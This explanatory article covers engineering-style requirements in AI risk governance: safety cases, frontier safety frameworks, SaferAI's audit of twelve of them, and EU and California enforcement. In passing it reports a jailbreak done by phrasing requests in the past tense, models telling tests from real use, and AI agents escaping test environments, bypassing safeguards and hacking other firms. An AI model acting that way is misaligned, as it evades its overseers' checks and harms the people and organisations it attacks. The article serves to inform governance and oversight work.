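# Engineering-style requirements in AI risk governance

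## The engineering terms and how they reached AI oversight

Engineering-style requirements in AI risk governance are written, checkable statements of what an AI system, or the company that builds it, must do to keep the risk of serious harm acceptable. The practice comes from the engineering of aircraft, missiles, nuclear plants and large software projects. Since about 2023, AI developers, standards writers and regulators have applied it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. They focus mostly on rare and very large harms, such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape their operators' control.

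### The vocabulary

A *requirement* is a statement of what a system or organisation must do or achieve, written so that someone can check whether it has been met. *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2018) defines it as a statement that expresses a need together with its constraints and conditions. By convention it contains the word "shall". NASA's *System Engineering Handbook* separates requirements from "expectations", which are wishes not yet turned into "shall" statements. For example, "The aircraft should be easy to stop" is an expectation, while "The aircraft shall stop within 1,500 metres on a wet runway at maximum landing weight" is a requirement.

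*Verification* checks that a product meets its requirements, and *validation* checks that the requirements described the right product. INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, phrases the two as "Did we build it right?" and "Did we build the right thing?" For verification, NASA engineers prove that the product meets each requirement, written as a "shall" statement, by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration. For validation, they check whether the product does its job under realistic conditions with typical users. A smoke alarm that sounds at exactly the specified density of smoke passes verification, but it fails validation if that density is so high that a sleeper would choke before it sounded.

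AI developers face the same gap when they rely on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained language models to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

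An *acceptance criterion* is the result, agreed beforehand, that counts as meeting a requirement. NASA's nearest term is "success criteria," which are the accomplishments a team must demonstrate at a review before its work may continue. Such a review is a *gate*, a decision point that work may pass only when listed conditions are met.

An *assumption* is a claim about the world that a plan or safety argument relies on without having established it. It is *load-bearing* if its failure would overturn the conclusion. NASA's glossary has no entry for "assumption", but NASA tells its engineers elsewhere to understand the assumptions behind their tests. It also warns them not to trust a part's good record when reusing it in a different system, because that record comes from a different environment.

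A *dependency* is a relation in which one safeguard, piece of evidence or decision is sound only if another is in place. Project planners draw dependencies as arrows between boxes, mainly to show the order of work. In a safety argument, a dependency also means that if the earlier item turns out to be faulty, the later one is no longer reliable.

The remaining terms name whole documents. A *risk register* is a maintained list of identified risks, each with an owner, a level, a planned action and a review date. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Unlike a file of test results, it must include an explanation of what the results prove.

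A *frontier safety framework* is an AI company's published policy for keeping severe risks from its most capable models at an acceptable level. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a chemical weapon, at which the company promises stronger safeguards.

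### Risks with a frequency and uncertainties without one

For some dangers, engineers can estimate how often harm will occur by dividing the number of accidents by the hours of use. The US Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) gives mishap rates of more than 10 per 100,000 flight hours in the mid-1950s and fewer than 2 in the late 1980s. A regulator can use figures like these to set a limit. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's limit for catastrophic failures, which is less than one per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. Because nobody can observe an aircraft for that long, engineers reach such numbers by probabilistic risk assessment, in which they map the paths that lead to an accident and estimate the likelihood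 of each step.

Even when an accident rate is reliable, its causes can remain uncertain. The Air Force Safety Agency compares two Navy fighters with somewhat similar missions, the F-4, which had no formal safety programme, and the F-14, which had one for its airframe. Material failure caused 9.52 accidents per 100,000 hours in the F-4 and 5.77 in the F-14. The agency warns that this difference does not prove the programme's merit, because the aircraft also differed in technology, contractors and operating conditions.

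Other dangers have no reliable frequency, and "uncertainty" describes them better than "risk" in the narrow sense. Advanced AI poses many such dangers. The worst harms people fear from it have mostly not happened, so there is little to count. Models also change quickly, so a year of safe use is evidence about last year's model, much as a reused part's record is evidence about how it performed in its old surroundings. Attackers cause some failures deliberately, by looking for a weak spot and then using it repeatedly. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who got past a model's safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense. They also report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so good test results may not carry over to the public release.

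People can still attach numbers to such dangers. Campos and colleagues suggest that, until fuller measurement is possible, developers describe a harmful scenario in words and cap its probability, for example at a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Structured surveys of experts could provide estimates for the steps in such a scenario. A figure of this kind makes a judgement explicit so that others can dispute it, but it is not based on a count of past events.

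Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot to the public, but its staff could not rule out in testing that the model would give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. The company adds a filter, a separate program that reads each question and draft answer and is meant to block anything that would help with such a weapon. Students, doctors and vaccine researchers will also use the chatbot, and nearly all of their questions about biology are harmless. The staff can count how often the filter lets a test question through, but they have no comparable way to count how often a release like theirs ends in an attack. This example is hypothetical, but according to Bengio and colleagues, several AI companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out the same risk.

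### From missiles to model releases

Aircraft makers of the 1940s largely flew a design, waited for an accident and then repaired the fault, a practice engineers called "fly-fix-fly". In 1946 two engineers, Amos Wood and William Stieglitz, argued in separate papers that makers should design safety in from the start. The US Air Force wrote that idea into a specification for ballistic missiles in April 1962, and that autumn the director of the Minuteman missile programme made safety work a contract deliverable. A standard for all the armed services, MIL-STD-882, followed in July 1969. McAllister and Turner record in *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E* that the standard's 1977 revision, the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements*, introduced hazard probabilities and the formal acceptance of risk.

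The safety case has a mainly British history. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) traces it to nuclear plants, which needed one to hold a licence under a 1965 act. The offshore oil industry adopted it later, after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 men in 1988. The public inquiry made 106 recommendations. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) notes that the first was that operators must submit a safety case for each installation. Regulations requiring this followed in 1992.

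Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later; by December 2025, twelve had published one. Lawmakers then began to refer to these documents. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with its AI Act, commits signatories to define measurable tiers of risk. California's Senate Bill 53 goes further by requiring large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, though each developer still chooses its own thresholds.

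It is unclear how much the companies actually borrowed. Campos and colleagues found that the early frameworks generally neither cited nor built on the risk management literature. The frameworks also lacked a well-defined *risk tolerance*, the most risk an organisation says it will accept. Risk management in older industries starts by setting this limit.

### The case for borrowing and the main doubt

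A company that states no risk tolerance still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, but Campos and colleagues point out that outsiders can hardly infer it from them. A written requirement gives the company, its testers and a regulator the same wording to refer to. This benefit is modest, but many of the other benefits depend on it, because nobody can hold a company to an expectation that each side understood differently.

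Advocates also expect that writing a safety case will reveal gaps early, while they are still cheap to fix. Wilkinson, an offshore safety official, considered this the main benefit of safety cases, ahead of the finished document. In one of his examples, an operator had modified a 1970s oil platform to take an extra pipeline. The operator noticed only while preparing the safety case that long stretches of pressure-relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, and it spent some £6 million fixing this. Before any regulator had examined their cases, other operators found that they could store less hazardous material. These are an insider's examples and not a controlled comparison, but they show a plausible mechanism, since preparing a safety case requires someone to describe the whole installation, often for the first time.

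The remaining attraction is accountability. Under the British system, whoever creates a risk must analyse it and show that the controls are adequate. Once the regulator accepts the safety case, departing from it is an offence. Wilkinson insists that this works only with a competent and independent regulator who can stop the activity. He had seen poor installations whose safety cases made them look better than they were. AI companies have largely worked without such a regulator. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described most AI risk management as voluntary and knew of no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk was acceptable.

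The main doubt about applying these methods to AI is that they were developed for systems whose designers understood them. In aviation software, that understanding makes detailed tracing possible. Where a failure could cause a catastrophic accident, the standard DO-178C requires engineers to trace every system requirement through two further layers of requirements to the source code and tests, and back again. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that this works because engineers can test code objectively against requirements, and that governance documents in ordinary language provide no basis for such tests.

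Language models add another difficulty because they contain no line of code that makes them, for example, refuse to help with weapons. Their behaviour comes from billions or trillions of numbers adjusted during training, and researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output. Training also only approximates the developer's goal. A model may learn to predict the next word when the developer wants accurate and helpful answers. Developers add safety training afterwards, but it can fail in languages that were rare in the training data. AI developers train a model, test it and then patch the problems they find. This is closer to fly-fix-fly than to the method that replaced it, which was based on the early missile engineers' view that safety must be designed in.

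The doubt is most serious for verification by tracing, which requires a view of the model's internals. Testing from the outside requires less, but the tester learns only about the inputs that somebody thought to try. Naming an owner for a risk or writing down an assumption requires no insight into the model, and is probably more useful where insight is poor. Much of what surrounds a model, such as access controls and the protection of its files against theft, is also ordinary engineering. Some safety specialists therefore think that AI companies have borrowed too little from engineering. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) says that existing work on AI safety cases has greatly influenced thinking about deployment, but argues for rebuilding it on established assurance practice, with attention to a system's capabilities throughout its life.

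## When a safety promise is precise enough to check

Requirements engineers review the wording of each requirement before anyone builds to it. In their standard 29148, ISO/IEC/IEEE give one clause to the characteristics of an individual requirement and another to those of a whole set, since requirements that are sound one by one can still conflict. Modern Requirements, which sells software for managing requirements, counts nine characteristics for the individual requirement. Five of them matter most for a safety promise:

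- *Necessary*: removing the requirement would leave a gap in what the system must do.
- *Unambiguous*: in the wording of INCOSE, readers can interpret it "in only one way by all intended audiences".
- *Singular*: it covers exactly one action or capability.
- *Feasible*: engineers can meet it with current technology, within cost and on schedule.
- *Verifiable*: someone can state a clear pass/fail criterion and apply it.

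The explanations of "feasible" and "verifiable" come from POSOMAS's *Checklist*, a set of questions for reviewers. The remaining four characteristics are that a requirement should be complete, correct, appropriate and written to an agreed pattern.

The tests are harder to pass than they look. Modern Requirements rejects "Increase website speed" as vague and offers "Increase website loading speed by 1 second" as a proper requirement, but a tester would still have to ask which page it covers, on what kind of connection, and compared with which earlier measurement.

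### Rewriting a company's promise

AI companies often word their safety commitments loosely. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that most companies hedge their commitments to pause development with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Google DeepMind similarly says that after a release, its safety cases and safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", which means watching how the released model behaves and how people use it.

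The sentence passes the test of necessity, because a safety case goes out of date as attackers learn and users change. It is also feasible, though only because the company can satisfy it by doing nothing. It fails the other three tests. It does not define "necessary" or specify who decides. It combines two tasks, revising a document and changing the safeguards, which different people would probably do at different speeds. Above all, "may" makes it impossible to break, so an auditor who found that the company had changed nothing after a serious incident could not record a failure.

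A checkable version needs an actor, a condition, an action and a deadline. With invented figures, it could read:

> If monitoring confirms that a user obtained an answer that the safety case says the safeguards will block, the head of model safety shall issue a revised safety case within 15 working days of the confirmation.

A separate requirement would cover the safeguards themselves, probably with a deadline in hours.

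The rewritten sentence specifies who must act and by when, but leaves the content of the revision to the people who will know more by then. Google DeepMind cannot know in advance what its monitoring will find, but it does not need the original wording to allow for that. Where even the trigger calls for judgement, a company can require the judgement itself, for example by stating that a named person shall decide within five days whether to revise the safety case, and shall record the reasons. An outsider can check whether that happened without being able to second-guess the decision.

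Some companies already make promises this precise. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promises to evaluate its models every three months or whenever their performance increases sixfold. Anthropic also schedules its evaluations by both elapsed time and changes in computing power. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves itself is met when a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace continues for several months. By contrast, xAI says that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are "material and unjustifiable", which leaves both the condition and the response open.

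### The same treatment for the chatbot filter

The company with the biology chatbot might begin with a sentence like "The filter should block dangerous biology questions where appropriate." A nervous manager might strengthen it to "The filter shall never let a dangerous answer through." The stronger sentence sounds safer, but it is neither feasible nor verifiable, because nobody can try every question that a user might type. A usable set of requirements, again with invented figures, would be:

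1. At least five working days before each release, the testing team shall confirm that the filter blocks at least 99% of a set of weapons-related questions that outside specialists wrote and the filter's developers have not seen.
2. By the same deadline, the testing team shall confirm that the filter blocks no more than 1% of a set of harmless questions from students, doctors and vaccine researchers.
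3. If the filter fails either test, the release manager shall postpone the release until it passes both.
4. If the filter stops responding after release, the chatbot shall refuse every question about biology until the filter is running again.

The second requirement exists because a filter that blocked everything would meet the first. Keeping the two separate also prevents arguments among the staff over whether a filter that met one figure but missed the other had "passed". Any software engineer could test the fourth requirement without knowing the model's internals, by switching the filter off and asking some questions about biology.

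The outside specialists' test set now largely determines what counts as "dangerous". If they left out a route to a weapon, the company could meet its requirement exactly and still release a harmful product, which is the gap between verification and validation again. The testers can use statistics to work out how many questions they need for a figure like 99% to be meaningful. Even this much precision would be unusual. Stelling and colleagues suggest measurable limits such as a refusal rate above 99% or a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. None of the companies they examined scored above 10% on setting such limits for its protections against misuse.

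### SaferAI's audit of twelve frameworks

That score comes from the most detailed published assessment of how much the frameworks commit companies to. Stelling and colleagues, working at SaferAI, examined all twelve companies that had published a framework following the Seoul summit. They turned the risk management scheme of Campos and colleagues into 65 weighted criteria, grouped under four headings of equal weight, and scored each company on each criterion. They published all 780 scores, each with the passages behind it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

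The scores run from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for a commitment that could hardly be better. A score of 25% means partial coverage with sparse detail, and 50% means a structured approach with important gaps. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher scored three of the headings and a second scored governance. Two others then checked the results for consistency across companies.

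Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice that any of the twelve had written down for each criterion.

| Heading | Median | Highest company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
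| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

Governance includes who owns a risk, who may challenge a decision and who audits the result. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators settled most of this long ago. Between them, the twelve AI companies have written down much of it, but few individual companies have adopted it. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero. They did better on rules for deciding whether a model may go ahead, where ten scored 50% or more. In risk analysis, even the companies' combined best practices score only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods may not exist yet. For instance, no company states its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity.

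One criterion is whether a company states the assumptions behind its protections against loss of control, meaning an AI system acting outside human direction. Google DeepMind scored highest, with 50%. It acknowledges that such protections rest on assumptions, such as what a model is inclined to do, but does not list them for any particular protection. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Among the rest, Meta came closest to addressing this by noting that deception could make test results unreliable.

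These figures have serious limits, several of which the auditors acknowledge. The auditors scored companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a careless company with a well-drafted policy would outscore a careful one that publishes little. They give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the customary summary of a model's tests and limits, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The auditors also did not judge whether the commitments were any good, so a company could earn marks for a capability threshold set too high to be triggered.

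Scoring also required judgement, since the line between "partially" and "moderately" addressed is not sharp. Other assessors reached different rankings. SaferAI put Meta (21%) slightly ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), while the AI Lab Watch project, which assessed more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

SaferAI also has an interest in the results. It helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third, as the auditors disclose. Three of the auditors, Siméon Campos, Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos, had also co-written the scheme that the criteria come from, so the audit partly measures agreement with their own idea of good practice. The auditors read Anthropic's policy as it stood in May 2025, but Anthropic replaced it in February 2026 with a version that drops its promise to pause unilaterally. Some other companies had already softened their wording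 during the audit. The quoted passages are therefore better evidence than the percentages, since a reader who disputes a score of 25% can still see the word "may" in the sentence behind it.

### When a vague promise has legal consequences

Until recently, a company that broke its own framework risked only embarrassment. Stelling and colleagues report that under California's Senate Bill 53, a large developer can now be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, although it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

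Whether a developer has broken its framework depends largely on the wording. A developer that promises a revised safety case within 15 working days breaks that promise if it misses the deadline, but one that says it "may" revise the case can hardly break anything. The law therefore gives precise wording force, but it also gives companies a reason to write vaguely. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments can expose a company to liability, and reply that this exposure is the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide. That is a fair answer from the public's point of view, but it is unlikely to persuade a company's lawyers. Penalties for broken promises work properly only if someone also sets a minimum for what companies must promise.

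California has not settled that minimum. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state still has to make. The report describes the law as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies gain the means to verify the companies' claims. Those claims can be checked only if they are specific enough to be wrong. California's choice will matter outside the state too, because New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks.

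At the federal level, the pressure is political. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists its four layers: controls on frontier models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. The article calls the accord "morally binding" and notes that it leaves room for later federal legislation. For now the administration prefers cooperation, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

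If an auditor can measure a company only against the company's own framework, vague wording leaves little to audit. When the company promises to act "as appropriate", the auditor can confirm that a meeting took place, but not that the company kept its promise.

In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that the accord also needs rules for auditors, partly to stop careless audit firms from undercutting careful ones. He has a commercial interest in such rules, but his worry about undercutting is reasonable, since a company that picks and pays its auditor has some reason to prefer a lenient one. An audit can also cover less than it seems to. Anthropic's earlier policy provided for an outside review about once a year, but the review covered only whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether the procedures had worked.

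Britain has taken a softer approach. On 12 October 2026 the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body for advanced AI, published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. The institute thinks that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. It wants to work with developers on technical best practice that could later inform formal standards, but states that it does not seek to impose requirements on them.

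There is a case for this order of events, since a standard that fixes a poor method in place can do harm. Engineers usually agree on what works before they write "shall", but until they do, nobody has to follow best practice. A month later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) raised this problem, noting that the institute is not a regulator and that the country has no legislation for frontier AI safety. The first of the ten gaps it identifies is the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee wants the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, which a company cannot do through careful drafting.

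### The objection that nobody can specify a general AI

All of this assumes that a company can say in advance what its AI system ought to do. Some AI safety researchers deny that this is possible, at least for the systems that worry them most. Their argument starts from what engineers do when a part must work the first time in a place where they cannot test it, such as deep space. The engineers know exactly what the part should do in every situation that matters. For example, a sensor must report a temperature so many times a second, within a stated error. They also understand why the part works, well enough to predict test results numerically. When a result differs from the prediction, they have found something they did not know. This understanding justifies their trust in the part under conditions they could not reproduce.

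For general AI, people would have neither a precise specification of correct behavior nor enough understanding of the system to check whether it meets one. An AI system that could run a business for years would be wanted because it could handle problems nobody had foreseen, so nobody can specify all the right decisions in advance. Specifying only prohibitions, such as "The system shall not break the law," does not help much, because no one can yet predict from a model's internals whether it would obey in a situation unlike its training.

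Trial and error can make up for poor understanding when mistakes do little harm and the tests resemble real use. The objectors expect neither condition to last. A very capable system would act in circumstances that no test could safely imitate, and some of its mistakes would be irreversible. They think such a system would need rigour at a minimum, but that nobody knows how to supply it, and they doubt that a long document on desired behaviour helps.

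The argument is strong where it applies, but it applies to fewer criteria than it seems to. Many of SaferAI's criteria concern what a company does, such as who makes decisions, how often it tests and whom it tells. A requirement like "The board shall receive the test results ten days before release" can be written without a theory of how a language model works. Governance also shows the widest gap between what companies typically promise and what their peers have shown to be possible, which we would not expect if ignorance about AI explained the low scores. The objection fits the low ceiling for risk analysis much better.

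Instead of specifying every output of a model, a company can set limits on what the system may do. It can also specify the system's surroundings, such as permissions, logs and ways to switch it off, and its statistical behaviour, such as the share of test questions that a filter must block. The objection applies most strongly to statistical requirements, because a rate holds only for questions like those in the test.

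Requirements on an AI system's surroundings are more reliable because ordinary software can enforce them whatever the model computes. If a hospital's record system rejects the AI system's credentials, the AI system cannot sign a discharge order. But this protection works only if the model cannot get around the barrier. The Commons committee refers to recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, gained access to government systems and bypassed safeguards. Such requirements also do not prevent harm from words alone, as when a chatbot explains how to make a weapon.

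### Requirements for AI agents

An AI agent is a system that plans a task and carries it out by operating other software, often over many steps. Because agents take actions rather than only giving answers, they have become the main systems on which people test ways to specify limits. Several studies from 2026 examine how people write these limits and whether the limits help.

Many software projects already contain an informal specification for coding agents, a file called AGENTS.md that tells them how to work on the project. Zietsman (2026), in *Structural Quality Gaps in Practitioner AI Governance Prompts*, collected 34 of these files and had three AI models score each one. A file earned up to one point for each of five things: a definition of success, criteria for judging the work, a boundary on what the agent may do, rules for different kinds of data, and a final check before anyone accepts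 the output. The average score was 2.81 out of 5. The typical file told the agent how to work but not how to tell whether the work was complete or correct, and one file referred the agent to a rulebook that did not exist.

Zietsman's main figure, that 37% of the scores fell below the line for structural completeness, is weak evidence. He puts that line at 3.0 when describing his method and at 2.5 when reporting results. The results also varied widely across the three scoring models, which placed 50%, 47% and 15% of the files below 2.5. The top-scoring file was his own, as he discloses, although the models scored it without being told who wrote it. His best-supported finding is that rules for handling different kinds of data were the weakest element, since all three models scored them lowest.

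In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) propose what a specification for an agent should contain. Before building an agent, a team must justify choosing it over simpler software using six criteria, including whether the team can observe progress and contain any harm. The team must also name a measurable benefit in advance, because otherwise it could declare almost any result a success. In their first example, an agent that coordinates hospital discharges must reduce delays by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. In their second example, an agent for reviewing code fails four of the six criteria, so the team should use an ordinary language model instead.

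If the agent passes, the team sorts its possible actions into three tiers. The hospital agent may read charts and compare medication lists on its own. It may draft discharge instructions, but a clinician must approve them. It may never sign discharge orders or change standing medication orders. The team also writes stop conditions, such as a maximum number of attempts or a deadline after which the agent must hand control back to a person. Arora and colleagues regard "keep trying" as a requirement in its own right, and they think omitting it commonly causes runaway behaviour. When a new model replaces the old one, the team must retest the boundaries between tiers as well as the agent's accuracy.

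This is a practical answer to the complaint that nobody can list every correct action, because the hospital can decide who signs without foreseeing each patient's case. It is not known whether the method makes agents safer. Arora and colleagues developed it with advice from two experienced practitioners and illustrated it with two invented examples. They name trials on real systems as the next step.

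Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Regret Dominates Surprise*, did test a limit of this kind, in which designers decide before release when an agent must change course or call a person. The agent computes a score between 0 and 1 from records of its dealings with a user:

score = P × S ÷ T, with a maximum of 1

P starts at 0.1 and grows by about 16% with each prompt the agent sends. S rises when the user responds slowly, refuses or gives up. T is the user's remaining trust, which starts at 1 and shrinks as high scores accumulate. At a score of 0.6, the agent must switch to more cautious behaviour, and at a higher critical value a human takes over.

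In the example, a care-home resident takes 15 seconds to acknowledge a medicine reminder instead of the expected 5, which contributes to an S of 1.58. After two unanswered reminders, with T at 0.8, the score is about 0.27 and the agent carries on. After five, with T at 0.6, the score is about 0.56. If the other values stayed the same, a sixth unanswered reminder would raise it to about 0.65, above the threshold.

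Almohammadi and colleagues ran 100 simulations to compare this rule with an agent that relied on sensors alone. Unnoticed failures fell from 96% to almost none, and the rule detected risk about 17.5 times faster. These results come from a simulated world that the researchers designed, in which a sensor could freeze and the rule did not depend on that sensor. The formula is precise, but its inputs measure a user's impatience more directly than they measure danger. The researchers also chose the formula's default weights themselves, drawing on psychological theories.

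For their second test, Almohammadi and colleagues took recordings of seven real language models on 208 scenarios from AgentHarm, a benchmark that hides harmful requests inside ordinary-looking tasks, and worked out what the rule would have changed. It helped two models, both of which had already refused more than 80% of the harmful tasks; one rose from 84.1% to 90.9%. The other five did not improve. They conclude that the rule amplifies a model's safety training but cannot replace it.

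## Acceptance criteria and how a test can show they are met

A precise figure in a requirement still needs a justification. The chatbot company could require its filter to block 99% of weapons-related questions or 99.99%, and testers could check either. To choose between them, the company has to estimate how much harm each figure would allow. It then needs a test large enough to distinguish a filter that meets the chosen figure from one that does not.

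### From tolerable harm to a test result

Campos and colleagues describe a chain that starts with a risk tolerance. They would eventually like it stated as probability times severity over time, such as a maximum yearly probability of a given amount of economic damage. In principle, they want regulators to set the tolerance through a democratic process, because it represents the risk that society, not only the company, accepts.

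The company then works out, step by step, how the harm could come about, and chooses two kinds of measurement. A *key risk indicator* stands in for the level of a risk, and is usually the model's score on a test of a dangerous ability. A *key control indicator* stands in for the strength of the safeguards, such as the number of conversations per month in which users get past them. Each risk threshold is paired with a control threshold, which the safeguards must reach once the model reaches the risk threshold. The *residual risk*, which remains after the company has applied its safeguards, should then be below the tolerance.

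Any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determine the third. A company that knows its tolerance and its model's capabilities can calculate how strong the safeguards must be. Campos and colleagues observe that, in practice, developers have few safeguards to choose from against the most serious risks, so the main thing they can vary is the model's capabilities.

Campos and colleagues give a fictional example in which a company must protect a model's files to a stated security level if the model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. The aim is to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year. To link the score to that limit, they suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The experts might be asked which hacking task a model would have to complete before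 it raised a criminal group's odds of getting malicious software into a large American company by 10 percentage points. Campos and colleagues concede that such links are still hard to establish.

Working through the same chain for the chatbot, with invented figures, shows how much the result depends on the middle steps. Suppose the company will accept a chance of at most 1 in 1,000 per year that its chatbot enables a biological attack. Its specialists guess that ten people a year will try to use the chatbot for an attack, and that one in a hundred of them would succeed if the model helped freely. Without a filter, the yearly chance of an attack would be about 10%, so the filter has to stop at least 99 out of every 100 of them. If each person tries about 100 questions, and one full answer is enough, the filter can fail on no more than about one question in 10,000.

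The company's original figure of 99% is far too low. A filter that fails on one question in 100 would give someone who asks 100 questions about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer.

A *safety margin* is an allowance for errors in estimates like these. Aircraft designers, for example, make structures strong enough for 1.5 times the greatest load they expect in service. If the chatbot company thought its guess of ten attackers could be wrong by a factor of ten, it could set its limit at one failure in 100,000 questions. Aircraft designers base their factor on a long record of measured loads, whereas the company would choose its own largely by judgement.

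### What the European Union requires

The European Union's AI Act makes parts of this chain legally required. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly, harms large enough to affect the public or the market as a whole. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply.

Companies that sign the Code promise to define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must refer to what a model can do, and at least one must be above the level the model has already reached. For risks outside a list in the Code's appendix, a company may use other criteria if tiers do not suit. Each company must also justify why its tiers make each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. It then applies them with a safety margin and may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise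 it must add safeguards or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, and then reassess the risks.

The margin has to allow for possible improvements to a model after the assessment, testers' possible failure to draw out its full abilities, and the possibility that users will get around the safeguards. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate" and does not specify its size. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but they may do so in words, for example by rating a risk "moderate". A company can therefore follow the Code without quantifying its risk tolerance. None of the twelve companies that SaferAI audited had stated its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity.

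The more demanding part may be the explanation a company must give the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models. Before release, the company must send the Office a report justifying in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The company must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full capabilities. The Office can then see how much the company's case depends on its safeguards.

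Companies still make most of the choices about acceptance criteria and testing. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks, and that their evaluations are hard to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification of such choices that would make them visible without dictating them.

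The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. This happened on schedule, although the EU postponed rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports. The AI Office can request information, test models itself, require safeguards and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as the first tool and formal powers as the fallback. These powers enforce the Act, not the Code, and signing the Code does not conclusively prove compliance.

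The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October it was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other firms. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents. In early December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies, and formal proceedings could begin that month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). These cases may be the first to indicate how closely the Office will examine a company's own judgement that a risk is acceptable.

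### How many clean attempts are enough

The chatbot company now wants to show that its filter fails on fewer than one weapons-related question in 10,000. Its testers send it such questions, and the filter blocks every one. How many must they send to show that the failure rate is that low?

If the filter's true failure rate is p, and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that n attempts all fail to get through is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers look for the failure rate at which a clean record would be so unlikely that they can rule out that rate and anything higher. By convention they take "unlikely" to mean a chance of 5%:

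(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

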